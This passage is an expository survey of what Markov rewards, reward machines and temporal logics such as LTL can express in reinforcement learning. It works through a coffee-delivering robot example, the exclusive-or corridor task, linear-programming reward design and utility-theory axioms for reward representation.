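# What temporal logics, reward machines and Markov rewards can and cannot express

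## Tasks, traces and three tests of what it means to express a task

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action the agent receives a number, its reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. A robot's sensors don't indicate that coffee on a desk is good or that a broken vase is bad, so a designer has to translate the task into a form a learning algorithm can use.

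A task is usually translated into a Markov reward, a number that depends only on the agent's current state, its action and the next state. A reward machine is a small automaton that keeps track of what has happened so far and bases the reward on it. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to state what programs should do, describes the wanted behaviour with a formula rather than numbers. Published comparisons of the three sometimes seem to contradict one another, often because they use "express" in different senses.

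### Environments, runs and traces

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, T, I, R, γ). S is a finite set of states and A a finite set of actions. T(s, a) gives the probability of each next state after action a in state s, and I gives the probability of each starting state. R(s, a, s′) is the Markov reward. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues), which compares seventeen ways to state an objective, defines the environment as the tuple without R and γ. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) counts γ as part of the environment.

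A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is stationary if it looks only at the current state, and deterministic if it never randomises. A policy at work in an environment produces a run ξ = s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, and the discounted return of that run is

G(ξ) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The value of a policy is its expected return, J(π) = E[G(ξ)], and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher J.

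Designers usually care about facts like "the robot is at the office" rather than raw states such as grid coordinates. Given a finite set P of labels for such facts, a labelling function L: S × A × S → 2^P maps each transition to the subset of P that holds there. Applying L to each transition in a run gives the trace, a sequence of label sets.

The example from here on is a delivery robot with four labels: coffee (it is at the coffee machine, where it fills its cup), office, base (its charging station) and damage (it has just broken something). The setting follows the office grid of Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, where the agent moves in four directions and breaks any decoration it steps on. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work through one run on this grid. The agent starts in cell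 (4,6), goes left to the coffee machine at (3,6), comes back to (4,6), then goes down twice to the office at (4,4). If the robot's base stands in the starting cell, the trace is

{base}, {coffee}, {base}, {}, {office}

where the opening {base} labels the initial state. The coordinates are gone. That is harmless as long as the labels still settle whether the robot has earned its reward, a condition that Parac and colleagues impose explicitly.

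The robot passes through (4,6) twice on this run. It has to go left the first time and down the second, which no stationary deterministic policy over positions can do. Some form of memory has to record whether the robot has picked up the coffee, and the three formalisms put that memory in different places.

### One task written three ways

One example task is "bring coffee to the office without damage", which here means reaching the coffee machine, later reaching the office, and breaking nothing before the delivery.

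As a reward table over positions, the task fails at once. The step from (4,5) to (4,4) should pay 1 if the robot has coffee and 0 if it does not, and the table has a single entry for that step. The designer can repair this by making the cup part of the state. If the run also stops at the first damage or the first delivery, the following Markov reward is correct:

| Cup before the step | Labels on the step | Reward |
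|---|---|---|
| empty | any | 0 |
| full | office, no damage | 1 |
| full | anything else | 0 |

This is a summary. The full table for a 12 × 9 grid has 864 rows, one for each combination of 108 cells, two cup states and four actions.

A reward machine carries the memory itself. It builds on the finite automaton, a tuple (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F) with a finite set Q of states, an alphabet Σ, a transition function δ: Q × Σ → Q, a start state q₀ and a set F of accepting states. The automaton reads a finite sequence one letter at a time and accepts it if the last state is in F. For the robot each letter is a set of labels, so four labels make an alphabet of sixteen letters. Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine as a tuple (U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ). U holds the ordinary states and u₀ is the start. F holds terminal states, which end the task whether it went well or badly. δᵤ maps a state and a label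 set to the next state, and δᵣ supplies the reward. In their general definition δᵣ(u) is a whole Markov reward function for the agent to use while the machine is in state u; in the "simple" version it is just a number for each state and label set. A simple machine is enough for the coffee:

| Machine state | Label set contains | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | damage | failed | 0 |
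| u₀ | coffee, no damage | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | neither | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (coffee on board) | damage | failed | 0 |
| u₁ | office, no damage | delivered | 1 |
| u₁ | neither | u₁ | 0 |

On the trace above, the machine goes through u₀, u₀, u₁, u₁, u₁, delivered. Its reward is not Markov over positions alone, but it is Markov over pairs of a position and a machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the environment and the machine together form an ordinary Markov decision process in which every policy keeps its expected return. A policy over these pairs can go left in ((4,6), u₀) and down in ((4,6), u₁), so it can take the different actions needed on the two visits to that cell.

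LTL builds formulas from labels, the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or), and four temporal operators. Each formula is true or false at each position i of an infinite trace, and a bare label is true at i if it belongs to the label set there. For the operators:

- X φ ("next") is true at i if φ is true at i + 1.
- G φ ("always") is true at i if φ is true at i and at every later position.
- F φ ("eventually") is true at i if φ is true at i or at some later position.
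- φ U ψ ("until") is true at i if ψ is true at some position j ≥ i and φ is true at every position from i up to, but not including, j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. Operators nest, so G F base means that the robot comes back to base again and again without end. The delivery task becomes

¬damage U (coffee ∧ ¬damage ∧ X(¬damage U (office ∧ ¬damage)))

This formula is true of exactly the traces on which the machine reaches "delivered". The English sentence also fits a shorter formula, F(coffee ∧ X F office) ∧ G ¬damage. It has the same pattern as a task in *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022), in which a robot must go to a button and then to a cylinder and never enter a blue region. But the shorter formula is false if the robot knocks over a vase an hour after the delivery, when the machine has already given its reward and stopped.

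*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls a temporal logic formula declarative, because it states what should happen, and a reward machine procedural, because it specifies how to reward the agent along the way.

### Three meanings of "express"

On the *trace test*, a task is a set of traces, and a formalism expresses it if some formula or automaton picks out exactly that set. Logicians usually compare languages this way. The test fits Markov rewards awkwardly because they give numbers rather than a yes or no. Abel and colleagues use a similar test for rewards, in which a task is a partial ordering of runs of some fixed length, and a reward expresses it if the discounted returns of the runs fall in that order.

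Under the *optimality test*, a task is a policy or a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if exactly those policies are optimal. Abel and colleagues also consider a looser variant, in which the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

Under the *ranking test*, a task is an ordering of all policies from worse to better, and a reward expresses it if J(π₁) < J(π₂) exactly when π₂ ranks above π₁. The test also applies to a formula if J(π) is the probability that a run of π satisfies it. Subramani and colleagues include LTL in their comparison this way. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) instead derive the ordering from preferences over outcomes. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, its distribution over outcomes is always at least as good.

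A reward that ranks all policies correctly also puts the right policies at the top, so any reward that passes the ranking test passes the optimality test. A proof that no reward passes the optimality test therefore shows that none passes the ranking test. A reward can pass the trace test and still fail both. Suppose a shortcut past the vases delivers the coffee at t = 5 with probability 0.8 and otherwise breaks something, while the long way round always delivers it at t = 20. With γ = 0.95, the reward machine values the shortcut at 0.8 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.62 and the long way at 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. It ranks the shortcut higher even though it rewards exactly the traces that satisfy the formula, and the shortcut satisfies the formula with probability 0.8 while the long way does so with probability 1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues, who turn formulas into reward machines, assume deterministic environments so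 that the optimal policy is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

This also explains a seeming contradiction in the literature. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, reward machines are less expressive than LTL because they match regular expressions and cannot cover infinite sequences. Subramani and colleagues find that each can express something the other cannot. The first claim is about sets of traces, while the second is about rankings, where LTL has its own limitation: a formula can only be true or false of a run, whereas a reward can take any value in between.

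### One environment or every environment

Each test also needs at least one environment, and authors differ on how many. Abel and colleagues start with a single environment, where the designer knows the states and transition probabilities and wants a reward that works there. They then consider several environments with the same states and actions, and prove that a task can be expressible in each one even though no single reward works in all of them. When a finite collection of environments does have a common reward, their algorithm finds it in polynomial time.

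Subramani and colleagues count formalism X as at least as expressive as Y if, in every environment, X can produce every policy ordering that Y can. The designer may write a new specification for each environment, so the result does not show that a single reward or formula would work across environments.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2023) study instructions such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". If the building is known, the designer can work out in advance which steps cut off the way back and enter a penalty for each in the reward table. The same table is wrong for a building whose doors lock differently. They prove that an ordinary reward can always match a requirement of this kind under one given transition function, but that, except in trivial cases, no single reward can match it under all of them.

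The coffee formula can be reused in a new building if somebody supplies a labelling function for that building, because the formula mentions labels and not cells. Subramani and colleagues give up this advantage by using the transitions themselves as the basic propositions of LTL. Their choice suits a study of orderings within one environment at a time, but it ties each formula to that environment's states and actions.

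### Making a single policy optimal

On the narrowest version of the optimality test the task is one stationary deterministic policy π*, and some Markov reward always expresses it. An appendix to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) contains the construction:

R(s, a, s′) = 0 if a = π*(s), and −1 otherwise.

No policy can earn more than 0, and π* earns exactly 0, so π* is optimal. Any policy that ever departs from π* in a state it actually reaches pays at least one penalty and ends up below 0. On this test, then, no task of this kind is inexpressible, and Skalse and Abate call the question "rather trivial" when posed this way. (Sets of several acceptable policies are another matter, and some of them defeat every Markov reward.)

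Abel and colleagues nevertheless give a two-state example in which no reward makes a certain deterministic policy the only optimal one. The two results are compatible. Abel and colleagues score policies by their value from the start state, and in their example a rival policy differs from the wanted one only in a state the agent never reaches, so the two policies must tie. In their proof, Skalse and Abate consider the best actions in every state, reached or not.

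The construction does not use transition probabilities, so the same reward singles out the same policy in every environment with those states and actions. This is of little use to the robot's designer, because the policy that brings coffee in one building can drive the robot into a wall in the next, and the reward would still favor it. The designer must also know the right action in every state before writing the reward, so there is nothing left for the robot to learn. Finally, the construction covers only stationary deterministic policies. If the state is only a position, the coffee run is not such a policy, and the construction does not apply until the cup or the machine state is added to the state.

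### Why some authors rank every policy

Skalse and Abate prefer the ranking test because training in complex environments, such as robotics, rarely finds an optimal policy. It therefore matters how the reward ranks the imperfect policies that training does produce. The 0-and-minus-1 reward passes the optimality test but can rank these policies badly. Suppose one robot follows π* until step t, then drives into a vase, which ends the run. It made one wrong move, so its return is −γᵗ. Another robot leaves π* at step t for a harmless detour, makes two moves that π* would not, and delivers the coffee late. Its return is −γᵗ − γᵗ⁺¹, which is lower, so the reward ranks it below the robot that broke the vase.

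Abel and colleagues make a related point with a small grid world that contains a goal and a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour but does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that never leaves the start. Subramani and colleagues add that an ordering of policies is the most fine-grained unit of comparison they know of. Dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable discards the order within each group, so any difference between formalisms that appears with such sets also appears with orderings. They also wanted to stay close to decision theory, where the question is which preference orderings a utility function can represent.

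The ranking test is very demanding, though. There are infinitely many stochastic policies, and hardly any designer has a view on whether a robot that delivers 31% of the time and idles otherwise is better or worse than one that delivers 33% of the time and occasionally breaks a cup. The partial orderings of Abel and colleagues ease this by letting the designer rank a few policies and leave the rest unranked. A formalism can also fail the ranking test over distinctions that nobody would want to make, such as between two policies that differ only in a state neither of them ever visits. And in an environment small enough for exact planning, the solver returns an optimal policy, so the order of the policies below the top has no effect on what the robot does.

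## What a scalar Markov reward can and cannot rank

A Markov reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal, but for some pairs of policies, no Markov reward makes only those two optimal. Abel and colleagues prove that each of their three kinds of task (sets of acceptable deterministic policies, orderings of those policies and orderings of runs) has instances that no Markov reward expresses. One small example proves the result for all three kinds. An ordering of runs can express detailed instructions, such as to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a subgoal in under twenty.

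### The exclusive-or task

Suppose a robot shuttles forever between a coffee machine and an office, which are joined by a north corridor (1) and a south corridor (2). The designer wants the robot to go out by one corridor and back by the other, in either direction. Let πᵢⱼ be the policy that leaves the machine by corridor i and the office by corridor j. Then π₁₂ and π₂₁ are acceptable and π₁₁ and π₂₂ are not, which is the "exclusive or" pattern from logic.

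Let xᵢ be the reward for leaving the machine by corridor i, and yⱼ the reward for leaving the office by corridor j. The robot starts at the machine, and it is there at every even step and at the office at every odd step, whichever corridors it takes. So

V₁₂ = x₁(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) + y₂(γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …) = (x₁ + γy₂) / (1 − γ²)

and the other three values have the same form. Adding them in pairs gives

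V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂

because x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂ each appear once on both sides. If the two loops are optimal with value v, the right-hand side is 2v. Neither π₁₁ nor π₂₂ can be worth more than v, so both are worth exactly v, and all four policies are optimal. The looser test, in which acceptable policies only have to beat unacceptable ones, fails too, since the left side would then have to be larger than the right.

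In Abel and colleagues' proof, runs go from the first state to the second under either action, so the same terms cancel. They add that no other transition function or γ would let a Markov reward express the task. An action that is optimal in one state stays optimal whichever optimal action the agent takes elsewhere, so a reward on position alone cannot make the right choice of corridor out of the office depend on the corridor the agent takes from the machine.

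The looser test does help with a slightly different task. Suppose the designer only wants to rule out taking the south corridor both ways, so π₁₁, π₁₂ and π₂₁ are all acceptable. No reward can give these three the same value and π₂₂ a lower one, because the identity above would give π₂₂ that value as well. But a reward of 1 for each trip by the north corridor and 0 for each trip by the south gives them values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74 at γ = 0.9, all above π₂₂'s value of 0.

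A more general obstacle follows from the proof behind their algorithm. Call two policies neighbours if they differ in exactly one state. By a standard result on policy improvement, one can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without its value ever dropping. If the starting policy is acceptable, every policy along the way is too, because the unacceptable ones all have lower values. It must therefore be possible to get from any acceptable policy to any other through acceptable neighbours. The two loops fail this condition because they differ in both states and no acceptable policy lies between them.

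The 2021 theorem is that some tasks in some environments cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, but *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates it as holding for every finite environment. Environments with a single state are an exception, because a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest always works there. The stronger version is true for environments with at least two states and two actions. If the only acceptable policies are two that differ in exactly two states, no Markov reward expresses the task.

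### Always moving in the same direction

Abel and colleagues give another example, in which an agent in a grid world may go left, right, up or down but must always go in the same direction. If the state is only the position (x, y), there are four acceptable policies, and any two of them differ in every cell. No Markov reward makes exactly these four policies optimal. If going left everywhere and going up everywhere were both optimal, a policy that goes left in some cells and up in others would be optimal too.

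Adding the last action to the state fixes this. With 108 grid cells, the robot then has 540 states, since the last action is one of four or, at the start, none. A reward of 1 for repeating the last action and 0 for anything else now works, because a robot that never turns gets a return of γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), and one that turns even once gets less. For the corridors, the designer would give a reward of 1 whenever the robot leaves by a different corridor from last time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues cite follow-up work from 2022 in which Abel and others resolve the exclusive-or example by constructing a richer state.

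The 2021 paper anticipates this reply. Abel and colleagues take the environment, including its states, as something the designer receives and does not alter. They are also wary of rewards that depend on the whole history, because the number of possible histories explodes with length and a learner has little hope of covering them. That is a fair reason to study fixed states, but it hardly counts against remembering one action, which multiplies the state space by five. The theorem is really about a task paired with a state space, and a designer who runs into it has usually learned that the state leaves out something the task depends on. (An automaton can supply such memory systematically.)

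### Computing a reward, or showing that none exists

Given an environment and a task, a designer can find out mechanically whether a suitable reward exists. The reason is that a policy's value is linear in the reward. Let ρ(s, a) be the policy's occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The policy's value is then the sum of R(s, a) ρ(s, a) over all pairs, or R · ρ for short. The designer can work out ρ from the transition probabilities, which makes "π₁ must beat π₂" a linear inequality in the unknown entries of R. Linear programming solves long lists of such inequalities efficiently. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm of Abel and colleagues goes as follows:

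1. Collect the "fringe", meaning every unacceptable policy that is a neighbour of an acceptable one.
2. Compute ρ for each acceptable policy and each fringe policy.
3. Require R · ρ to be the same for all acceptable policies and at least ε lower for every fringe policy.
4. Maximise ε. If the maximum is above 0, return R. Otherwise no Markov reward expresses the task.

Step 4 needs a bound on the rewards because multiplying them all by ten also multiplies ε by ten. Comparing the acceptable policies with the fringe is enough, because any other unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time until it enters the acceptable set. The last policy before it enters is in the fringe and is at least as good as the original policy. The paper bounds the size of the fringe by the number of actions times the number of acceptable policies. The bound should also include the number of states as a factor,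 since neighbours can differ in any one of them, but the total stays polynomial.

For orderings of policies or runs, the program has one constraint per comparison. The running time is again polynomial, but in the length of the designer's written task description. A grid with 108 cells and four actions has 4¹⁰⁸ deterministic policies, around 10⁶⁵, which is too many to order completely, so the designer has to pick the comparisons that matter.

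By Gordan's theorem, a standard result on linear inequalities, there is no reward that satisfies a list of strict comparisons exactly when some weighted mixture of the higher-ranked policies has the same occupancy measure as a mixture that puts the same weights on their lower-ranked counterparts. In the corridors, an even mixture of the two loops uses each corridor from each end as often as an even mixture of π₁₁ and π₂₂. No reward on single transitions can distinguish these mixtures, so none can rank both policies in one mixture above both policies in the other.

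All this assumes that rewards can be arbitrary real numbers. A designer might prefer a readable reward that is always 0 or 1, but Abel and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists for a given list of policy comparisons is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle, a version of the satisfiability problem. Each variable gets two end states, one for true and one for false, and an action that leads to either with probability one half. This action must rank strictly between a certain reward of 0 and a certain reward of 1, so exactly one of the two states has reward 1. Each clause of the puzzle becomes an action that leads to three of these states with equal probability, and a suitable comparison ensures that the clause holds.

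To look for one reward that works in several environments, the designer can put the constraints from all of them into one program. Such a reward may not exist, which Abel and colleagues prove with an example. The agent starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, and should take action a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂. In one environment, a₁ means "stay" and a₂ means "switch", so correct behaviour ends up in s₁ for good. In the other, the meanings are swapped, so correct behaviour ends up in s₂. A reward on states has to favour s₁ in the first environment and s₂ in the second.

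They conclude that the designer must know precisely which environment the agent will inhabit. The example supports a weaker conclusion, because it relies on rewards that depend only on the state, a restriction stated in the proof. The 0-and-minus-1 reward, applied in s₁ and s₂, makes the same policies optimal in both environments. They suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that also depend on actions, but they do not construct one.

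### How often random tasks fail

To see whether inexpressible tasks are rare, Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, using 200 sets for each data point. The default environment had four states, three actions, γ = 0.95 and a fixed, randomly chosen transition function, and each set contained two policies by default. They varied, one at a time, the number of actions, the number of states, γ, the number of acceptable policies, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another.

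In nearly every setting, some of the tasks were inexpressible, though clearly more were expressible under the looser test. The expressible share also fell as the sets of acceptable policies grew, and it fell most clearly as the policies in them became less alike. We would expect that last result if acceptable policies must be connected through neighbours, which are policies that differ in the action taken in just one state. Four states and three actions allow 81 deterministic policies, each with 8 neighbours, so two different policies picked uniformly at random are neighbours only one time in ten.

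For the same reason, the experiment gives little idea of how often a Markov reward would fail to express a real task. Designers do not pick acceptable policies at random, and two good ways of delivering coffee probably have much in common. The paper also warns that the trends may be specific to the environments chosen.

In a further experiment, they tested a designed reward on a learning agent in their grid world with the goal and the fire, where a move slips sideways with probability 0.35. The two policies they counted as acceptable are very cautious. Next to the fire, the agent moves in a safe direction and waits for a slip to carry it onwards. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, quickly found one of these policies under the designed reward. Under the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different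 behaviour. The comparison is uneven because, as the authors say, the designed reward already contains a great deal of information about the answer.

### Preferences that a reward can represent

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. The exclusive-or task seems to refute this, at least for Markov rewards. Other researchers have instead worked out which preferences a reward can represent.

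They build on the utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which concerns preferences over lotteries, that is, over probability distributions on outcomes. Here the outcomes are runs. The theorem has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
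- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u on outcomes whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same order. A designer who wants coffee, but would not accept even the smallest chance of a broken vase to get it, violates the continuity axiom.

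These axioms alone are enough for the hypothesis to hold for rewards that can depend on the past. Bowling and colleagues point out that the designer can give the reward r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h) for a transition t after history h, and these rewards add up to the utility of the run. Computing them may require a complete memory of the run, so the hypothesis needs a further condition to hold for Markov rewards.

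Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, propose *memorylessness*, which requires the designer to rank what could happen after a run reaches state s the same way as if the run had started in s. The coffee task violates this when the state records only the robot's position, because going on to the office is worth something only if the robot has already been to the coffee machine. The task no longer violates it if the state also records whether the robot has the cup.

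Memorylessness does not guarantee an ordinary sum of rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that under this condition each transition needs two numbers, a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) on everything that follows. To remove the multiplier they need *additivity*, which roughly means that the designer can optimise each part of a run separately and ignore the parts that are already settled. A still stronger condition, *path-obliviousness*, suits tasks such as chess, where only the final position matters. The table gives the utility of a transition t followed by a run h under each of these conditions and under the one that Bowling and colleagues use.

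| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of t followed by h |
|---|---|
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t) u(h), with m(t) > 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t) u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(last state) − φ(first state), for some function φ |

*Temporal γ-indifference* requires that putting t in front of two lotteries A and B shrinks the difference between them by a factor γ(t). Bowling and colleagues state this without mentioning utilities, as an indifference between two mixtures:

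1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

To derive the reward, let A be a run h and B the empty run, which has utility 0. Multiplying the resulting equation by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t) u(h), where u(t) is the reward. The converse also holds, so the five axioms describe exactly the preferences that a Markov reward with such a discount can represent.

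The exclusive-or task breaks the fifth axiom. Let A be leaving the office by the south corridor and B leaving it by the north. The designer prefers A if the robot left the machine by the north corridor, and B if it left by the south. A factor γ(t) can shrink the difference between A and B to zero but cannot reverse its sign, because γ(t) is never negative. Bowling and colleagues suggest adding the state of a finite automaton to the designer's states, so that the axiom only has to hold for these richer states. This is the last-action repair restated in terms of preferences.

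### Why the discount may have to vary

The γ(t) in the theorem can differ from one transition to the next, unlike the fixed discount of a standard Markov decision process, so one formula covers several kinds of task. A constant γ(t) below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a constant γ(t) of 1 gives an undiscounted sum. If γ(t) = 0 on the step that delivers the coffee, rewards after the delivery don't count toward the return.

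*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) had already argued that a fixed discount is too restrictive. It ranks pairs of a state and a policy rather than runs, partly because a run that risked disaster but escaped it does not show what the agent would have done had things gone differently. The paper adds three axioms to the four classical ones: the designer is indifferent between policies that produce the same behaviour; plans made before an action agree with preferences after it; and a policy's utility is the limit of the utilities obtained by following it for more and more steps before switching to another policy. The result is again a reward plus a multiplier, and the multiplier may exceed 1 on some steps as long as the future is discounted in the long run.

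Pitis gives the example of an agent that walks along a cliff for ever. There are three parallel paths, and the agent can jump down a level but never climb back. The designer assigns a utility of 50 to staying on the high path, 0 to staying on the middle path and 100 to staying on the low path, and also assigns utilities to various plans that include jumps. With γ = 0.9, the only reward that fits the best behaviour gives −30 to staying on the high path and −20 to staying on the middle one, which reverses their order. The reward for one more step on the middle path has to reflect how much the designer minds delaying the jump by one step. The discounted sum of that reward is then the value of never jumping, even if the designer gave that plan a different utility. Pitis shows that this reversal occurs for every fixed γ below 1, although the designer's utilities satisfy all seven axioms.

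This problem does not arise on the optimality test. Let U* be the utility of an action or a state when the agent behaves optimally afterwards. For any fixed γ below 1, Pitis proves that the reward R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ E[U*(s′)] gives the right optimal policy and the right optimal values. Only suboptimal policies can be ranked in the wrong order. Like Skalse and Abate, he considers this potentially serious, because an agent may never find the optimal policy.

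Bowling and colleagues also describe how to recover the reward r(t) and discount γ(t) from a designer whose preferences satisfy their axioms. The procedure sorts the single transitions t and the doubled ones t·t from worst to best. It then uses binary search to find, for each item, the probability at which the designer is indifferent between that item and a gamble on the best and worst items in the list. This gives r(t) directly, and γ(t) follows from u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t) r(t) unless r(t) is zero. A real designer may not be able to answer such questions consistently.

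### Recent work on the axioms

Since 2025, several papers have relaxed different axioms. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for lexicographic rewards, which are lists of numbers compared entry by entry, with later entries used only to break ties. These rewards suit a designer who cares more about keeping the vase intact than about any amount of coffee.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) studies agents that receive a bonus for acting unpredictably, a common practice. No Markov reward can express a preference for randomness itself, because the value of tossing a coin between two actions is the average of their values and never exceeds the better one. The paper keeps Pitis's equation but applies the independence axiom only to randomness that comes from the environment, so a bonus for the agent's own randomisation no longer counts as irrational. The authors treat this restriction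 as their central modelling choice, and it is hard to see how mathematics alone could settle whether it is right.

Abel and Ho similarly compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences over policies to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same way. They treat von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms as one possible way to connect rewards to preferences, and leave open which others are worth having.

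Memorylessness is the axiom that matters most for tasks like the coffee delivery. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) drops this axiom and lets the past affect the designer's preferences at each stage, but only through a quantity k that a fixed rule updates at every step. It still requires dynamic consistency, which means that if one plan is at least as good as another after every possible next state, given the updated k, it must be at least as good now.

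## Reward machines and logics over finite traces

An automaton's finite memory is enough for the coffee delivery and many other tasks, but the standard temporal logic for finite traces can express only part of what an automaton can track.

### From histories to pairs of states

A non-Markovian reward assigns a number to every finite history of states and actions. A designer can't list these numbers in a table, because there are infinitely many histories. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove proposed that the designer attach a reward to a formula about the past, such as "someone asked for coffee earlier, and the robot has coffee now". An algorithm then adds to the environment's state the information about the past that the formula needs. This description of their method follows *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018).

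Brafman and colleagues get this information from automata. The designer lists pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ) of a formula and a number, and at each step the agent receives rᵢ for every φᵢ that is true of the history so far. Each formula has a finite automaton with transition function δᵢ and accepting states Fᵢ. The new state is (q₁, …, qₘ, s), which holds the current state of every automaton and of the environment. If σ is the letter that encodes the step (s, a), the reward is

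R′(q₁, …, qₘ, s, a) = the sum of rᵢ over all i with δᵢ(qᵢ, σ) ∈ Fᵢ

The right-hand side does not depend on the history, so the reward is Markov on the new states. As with the coffee machine, an optimal policy for the enlarged environment is also optimal for the original task.

Two traces are equivalent if every continuation yields the same rewards after one as after the other. A reward machine only has to distinguish traces that are not equivalent. Since its memory is finite, one exists exactly when there are finitely many classes of equivalent traces, and these classes can serve as its states. The coffee task has three classes: no coffee yet, coffee on board, and finished. The machine given earlier has separate states for "failed" and "delivered", but both belong to the finished class because every later reward is 0.

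### Which rewards a machine can pay

A simple reward machine, whose outputs are constants, can pay a given reward function on finite traces exactly when two conditions hold:

- The function takes only finitely many values.
- For each value, the set of traces that earn it is regular.

A reward machine with n states and k letters has nk transitions, so it can output at most nk different rewards. A finite automaton can recognise the traces whose last reward is v by simulating the machine, storing its latest reward, and accepting if that reward is v. The set of these traces is therefore regular. Conversely, given one automaton for each value, a reward machine can run them all in parallel and output v whenever the automaton for v accepts.

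In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) prove that this side-by-side construction is correct for any list of rewarded formulas, including formulas that are true at the same time. If a designer assigns a reward of 1 to a coffee delivery and 2 to a mail delivery, the machine runs two automata and can output a reward of 0, 1, 2 or 3. With n formulas, the machine needs at most 2ⁿ different rewards.

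The first condition rules out a penalty at each step equal to the number of vases broken so far, because that number has no upper limit. It also rules out a reward of 1/t at step t. The condition restricts individual rewards but not their sum, so a machine can still penalize the robot by 1 for each vase as it breaks. The total undiscounted penalty then equals the number of vases broken.

The second condition rules out a reward of 1 whenever the robot has visited the coffee machine and the office equally often. This reward takes only two values, but the difference between the two visit counts can grow without limit, so computing the reward requires a counter or a stack. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to reward machines.

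In the general definition, a machine outputs a whole Markov reward function instead of a constant, so it can give different rewards for two transitions with the same labels. But its state still changes only with the labels, so the state cannot record which of the two transitions occurred. In a finite environment, the two conditions then apply separately for each possible last transition. Given that transition, the reward must take finitely many values, each on a regular set of traces.

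Neither condition matters if the task has a deadline. If no run lasts more than 500 steps, there are only finitely many traces, and every finite set of traces is regular. So a machine exists for any reward function, though it may be far too large to build.

A designer who turns a formula into a reward also has to decide when to give the reward. "The robot has been to the office" becomes true at the first visit and stays true, so a machine that gives a reward whenever the formula is true also gives one at every later step. Camacho and colleagues avoid this in their coffee task by adding a clause that requires the robot, once it has coffee, to be at the office only at the last step of the trace. Brafman and colleagues instead describe adding a "stop" action that ends the run and giving rewards only for the formulas that are true at that point.

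### Temporal logic on traces that end

LTLf uses the same operators as LTL, but "always" and "eventually" apply only up to the last step. X φ is false at the last position, whatever φ is, because there is no next step. LTLf can therefore refer to the end of the trace with the formula Last, short for ¬X true, which holds only there.

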